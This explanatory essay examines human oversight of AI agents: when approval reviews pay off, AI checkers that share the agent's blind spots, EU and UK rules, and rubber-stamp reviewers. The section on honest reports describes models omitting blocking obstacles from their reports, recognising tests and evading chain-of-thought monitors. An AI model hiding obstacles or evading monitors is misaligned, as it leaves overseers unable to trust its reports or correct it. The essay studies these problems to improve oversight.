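One approach is to ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model built to work this way. It fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, it keeps working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user never replies, it can make sensible assumptions, but it waits before making consequential decisions.

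The best argument for requiring human approval only for irreversible actions is that approval comes before the harm and few actions need it. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its developer interface, a session of 500 actions contains about four of them, few enough for a user to read each request carefully. The difficulty is identifying those actions, because an agent that doesn't realise a folder holds the only copy of some records won't ask before deleting it.

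According to the summary in *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on making it easy for people to step in while agents work, rather than on imposing rigid controls. A law requiring people to approve every action would impose a method that Anthropic's experienced users tend to abandon.

Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. The longest runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. The length grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that the models' abilities hadn't been limiting it. But the runs may also have grown because people learned to set longer tasks or became careless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells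 Claude Code.

Monitoring works only if the person notices a problem in time to stop it. Suppose a user with several agents checks each one every two minutes, and a harmful action becomes permanent 30 seconds after it starts. Even if the user recognises every problem at a glance, they will catch only a quarter of these actions in time. The same user would catch every problem that takes an hour to do damage, such as a growing cloud computing bill. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warn that agents often work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow.

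A third group would hand routine checks to another AI system. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a Codex feature that passes the final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent. Osmani argues that when a person delegates a whole task, verification shifts from the person to evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a bug. The agent can have this evidence ready by the time the person wakes up. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes universal AI monitoring of what Astra and similar models do inside the company, including the reasoning they write out as they work.

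If an AI checker reviews the work, people could audit a random sample of it. An audit shows how often the checker fails, but usually too late to prevent the failures it finds, so this approach suits work where mistakes are easy to undo.

Finally, some people want humans to keep making certain decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham says that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments must shape AI's future. He was talking about AI as a whole and didn't list decisions that only a person may make.

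Coyne's account of authority concerns annotators, but it also gives a reason to have such a list. Some people's decisions count because of who they are. Coyne adds that people with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. When a town council chooses between a library and a swimming pool, for example, there may be no correct answer for a machine to predict more accurately than the council could.

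A company could follow all four approaches, each for different kinds of work. They conflict mostly over actions that are too risky to leave unchecked and too numerous for a person to check carefully. For those actions, it helps to compare what a review costs with what it saves.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

- **p** is the chance that the action contains a serious error.
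- **d** is the chance that the reviewer catches the error.
- **L** is the loss avoided by catching it.
- **c** is the cost of the review.

Suppose a programmer paid $45 an hour spends 20 seconds on each request, so c is $0.25, and a serious error would cost $1,000. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so for them d is 0.136. Their review is worth its cost only if more than about one action in 540 contains a serious error. Auto mode, the AI classifier in the same experiment, stopped 89%. If its checks also cost $0.25 each, it would be worth using if more than about one action in 3,560 contained a serious error. An automatic check probably costs much less, and at $0.02 the threshold would be about one in 44,500.

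The table adds a careful reviewer who spends five minutes on each action, at a cost of $3.75, and catches 80% of errors, though that percentage is a guess.

| Loss avoided | Quick look by a person | Careful review by a person | Automatic check at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 356 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 540 | 1 in 213 | 1 in 3,560 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 54,400 | 1 in 21,300 | 1 in 356,000 |

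Careful review needs a higher error rate than a quick look to break even, but it is worth more when errors are common. With $1,000 at stake and one action in 100 faulty, a quick look gains $1.11 on average after its cost, and a careful review gains $4.25. Most approval prompts get a quick look, which is the best kind of human review only when the error rate is between about one in 540 and one in 190. At higher error rates, careful review is better.

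A second check is useful only for the errors it catches that the first one missed. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. Without auto mode, a person's quick look at each command saves $1.36 on average and costs 25 cents. If auto mode runs first, only about one in 900 of the commands it allows is dangerous. The testers stopped just 5% of those dangerous commands, so the quick look saves about six cents on average and still costs 25. It would pay for itself only if a serious error cost more than about $4,500.

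Waiting for approval also costs money. If an agent stops overnight and the delay costs $20, a quick look saves money only if at least about one action in seven is faulty. This is a strong reason not to interrupt long tasks for minor matters.

Developers can also reduce the need for review by making mistakes cheaper. If automatic backups turn a $1,000 loss into $20 of restoration work, a quick review saves money only when more than one action in 11 is faulty. Backups don't require anyone's attention when the mistake happens, so for work on files they may be a better investment than more approval prompts.

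### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on p, which nobody knows when an agent starts a new kind of work. If people check n actions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in 3,560 therefore takes about 10,700 clean checks. At $3.75 each, these would cost about $40,000, and the company might have to repeat them for a new model that behaves differently.

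Even that assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they miss 86% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, an agent could pass 1,000 checks without a refusal and still make a serious error in one action out of 45, so an approval log with no refusals is poor evidence that the agent is safe.

An average value of p can also hide a small group of much riskier actions. Suppose one action in 2,000 is faulty overall, but nearly all the faults are in the 1% of actions that touch a live database, where one in 20 is faulty. Checking every action with a quick look would lose money. Checking only the database actions would cost a hundredth as much, catch nearly as many errors, and save $6.80 per 25-cent look. Selective review depends on identifying the risky actions in advance, though, and an agent can do harm in places nobody thought to check.

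Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because the rule treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000 the same as a one in a million chance of losing $1 million. Both average $1 per action. Over a million actions, the smaller losses add up fairly predictably to about $1 million. The larger loss may never happen, but there is a 26% chance that it happens at least twice, and a company that could absorb $1 million in small losses might not survive losing $2 million or more.

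Insurance can spread financial losses, but it can't reverse a death or make leaked medical records private again. That is a good reason to ask a person before an action that could cause such harm, even when the average saving is less than the cost of asking. The company's estimate of L may also leave out harm to customers and the public, which is one reason Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate work that nobody can afford to check.

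The rule also assumes that d is the same for every error. An AI checker may miss some errors for the same reason the agent makes them, especially if both come from the same model. Suppose a checker stops nearly 99% of ordinary errors but none of the 10% that come from weaknesses it shares with the agent, so that it stops 89% of errors overall. Adding a second copy of the checker would reduce the misses only from 11% to about 10%, because both copies miss the same errors. If d were the same for every error, the second copy would reduce them to about 1%.

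A human reviewer could help here by catching errors that machines miss. The experiment with planted commands gives little support for this, but its participants were clicking through prompts, and the vendor had written the commands. In real work, the errors that an agent and its checker share could be more obvious to a person, and a careful reviewer might find many of them.

### Why oversight depends on honest reports

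A person who reviews an agent's finished work usually starts with the agent's account of it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from four quarterly files, and one file is missing. If the agent reports this, the manager can find the file in a minute. If the agent estimates the missing quarter and delivers a total without saying so, the manager has no reason to suspect a mistake and would have to redo the work to find it.

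OpenAI found a problem of this kind in two models it released in November 2026, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra not to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the same models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore behave better while giving a less complete account of what it did.

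A small change in reporting can make a large difference to a reviewer. In the invented figures below, an agent does 1,000 jobs and meets an obstacle in 50 of them, and the reviewer opens only the jobs in which it reports one:

| | Agent reports 90% of obstacles | Agent reports 60% of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs the reviewer opens | 45 | 30 |
| Jobs with an unreported obstacle | 5 | 20 |
| Jobs that look fine | 955 | 970 |

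The reviewer has less to do in the second case but misses four times as many problems. Finding the 20 hidden problems would require opening 970 jobs that look fine. A company that counted only reported problems would think the agent had improved.

Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which is encouraging because changing instructions costs much less than changing a model's training. But another company that builds a product on the same models has to write and test its own instructions. The tests also don't show how often the models leave obstacles out of their reports in ordinary use, or why. Graders in training may have given higher scores to reports that sounded finished, just as annotators sometimes reward confident answers.

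Other results in the system card make the problem harder to measure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A model that recognises a test might report its obstacles during the test and omit them at other times.

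Mowshowitz concludes that this kind of monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. Results from "some tests" are not enough to support that conclusion. Mowshowitz also accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Developers can make reviewers less dependent on what an agent reports. A program can list every command that failed and every file the agent looked for and didn't find, then put that list next to the agent's summary. The list would show the missing sales file, but not whether the agent misunderstood the request. Asking a second model to criticise the summary would help much less if that model saw only the summary.

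### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

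Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company could comply by monitoring a system and stepping in when necessary. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt from this requirement.

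None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, is now 2 August 2028. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an account of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, lists Article 14 among the provisions whose dates would move. Because the Act classifies systems largely by their use, an ordinary coding agent may never come under Article 14.

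Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum essay, regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around this. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

On 30 November 2026, the UK called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI. They aren't law, but Burnham wants to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Three concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. The other is that AI should do what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This wording is closer to Anthropic's preference for monitoring than to a rule that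 people must approve each action.

Governments could sign such an agreement without knowing how to keep it. The UK's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems. The agreement would probably have more effect if it required developers to pass specific tests before claiming that people could step in.

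### Whether a required reviewer is more than a formality

Suppose a bank gives a loan officer 400 automated decisions to confirm in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the applicant's file. The officer will confirm nearly all of them, and the bank can then tell applicants that a person made the decision. The World Economic Forum essay calls this kind of oversight "compliance theatre".

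A reviewer like this can make things worse if the bank relaxes its other checks. Suppose an automatic check stops 89% of serious errors. The bank adds an officer who catches 5% of the errors the check misses, then loosens the check so that it stops only 80%, because it was raising too many false alarms. Together they stop 81%, fewer than the automatic check originally stopped alone.

Defenders of required review can reply that a person must be answerable for a decision, even if that person rarely changes it, because a classifier can't be disciplined or questioned by a tribunal. A refused applicant can ask an officer for reasons and complain if the reasons are poor. An officer who may have to defend a refusal also has a motive to look at it properly.

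This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but the final reviewer is often the wrong one. The loan officer controls neither the software nor the number of files to review. Blaming the officer for a missed error would excuse the people who could have prevented it. Passi and Singh argue that builders and deployers should share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to individual users. On that view, the manager should answer for setting the target of 400 files, and the developer for building a system that hides its mistakes.

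A regulator could test whether a reviewer is a formality by planting known errors among the decisions under review. The approval rate alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who approves 97% of decisions may be right to do so. If a bank plants 50 faulty decisions in a reviewer's files and the reviewer catches seven, the true catch rate is probably between 7% and 26%, so most errors are getting through. The World Economic Forum essay similarly calls for laws that require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

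Even a reviewer with plenty of time may lack the kind of authority that would justify leaving a decision to a human regardless of accuracy. On Coyne's account, a lone annotator has no such authority, and the same seems true of a lone loan officer. A judge does have it, because a judge's power comes from a legal system that citizens can change.

Coyne's account also suggests a limit to this argument, because authority can be delegated, as when governments hand decisions to independent agencies. Citizens could perhaps choose to delegate some decisions to an AI system too, much as cities let software time their traffic lights. They would still need people with the power to take those decisions back and the knowledge to recognise when they should.

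### Keeping the skill to review

People may lose that knowledge if AI does the work that used to teach it. The World Economic Forum essay gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually become worse at spotting strategic omissions, such as a clause left out to benefit the other side. The essay argues that better AI can weaken oversight in this way, because people hand over more work to better systems.

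When reviewers lose skill, their catch rate, d in the review rule, falls. If d halves, errors have to be twice as common before a review is worth its cost. A company that followed the rule would then ask for fewer reviews, which would give the reviewers even less practice.

The essay recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. The loss of output could be small. If AI makes a job 3.6 times faster and an employee spends a tenth of their time working without it, their output is 3.34 times the old level instead of 3.6, a loss of about 7%. Practice can also serve as an audit. If the lawyer drafts a contract alone and then compares it with the AI's version, they can see what each missed. Forming a view before seeing the AI's should also reduce automation bias.

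Practice may not be enough where AI has become much better than the expert. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts answer about 65% correctly. The essay puts the strongest version of GPT-4 at 39% in late 2023 and the leading model of 2026 at roughly 94%, though it cautions that the scores aren't perfectly comparable. If the expert and the 2026 model make their mistakes independently, the expert is right on about 11% of the questions that only one of them gets right. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 94% to 65%.

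To improve on the model's answers, the expert needs evidence that an answer is wrong, such as a failed test or a specific mistake in the working, and not just a different answer of their own. The skill worth preserving may therefore not be the one AI has replaced. The people who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had to know number theory and Lean, but they didn't have to be able to follow 17 million lines of proof. An accountant who oversees automated bookkeeping may need more practice at tracing an odd total to its source than at entering invoices. But many accountants learned to trace totals by entering invoices, so firms that automate the invoices will have to teach tracing another way.
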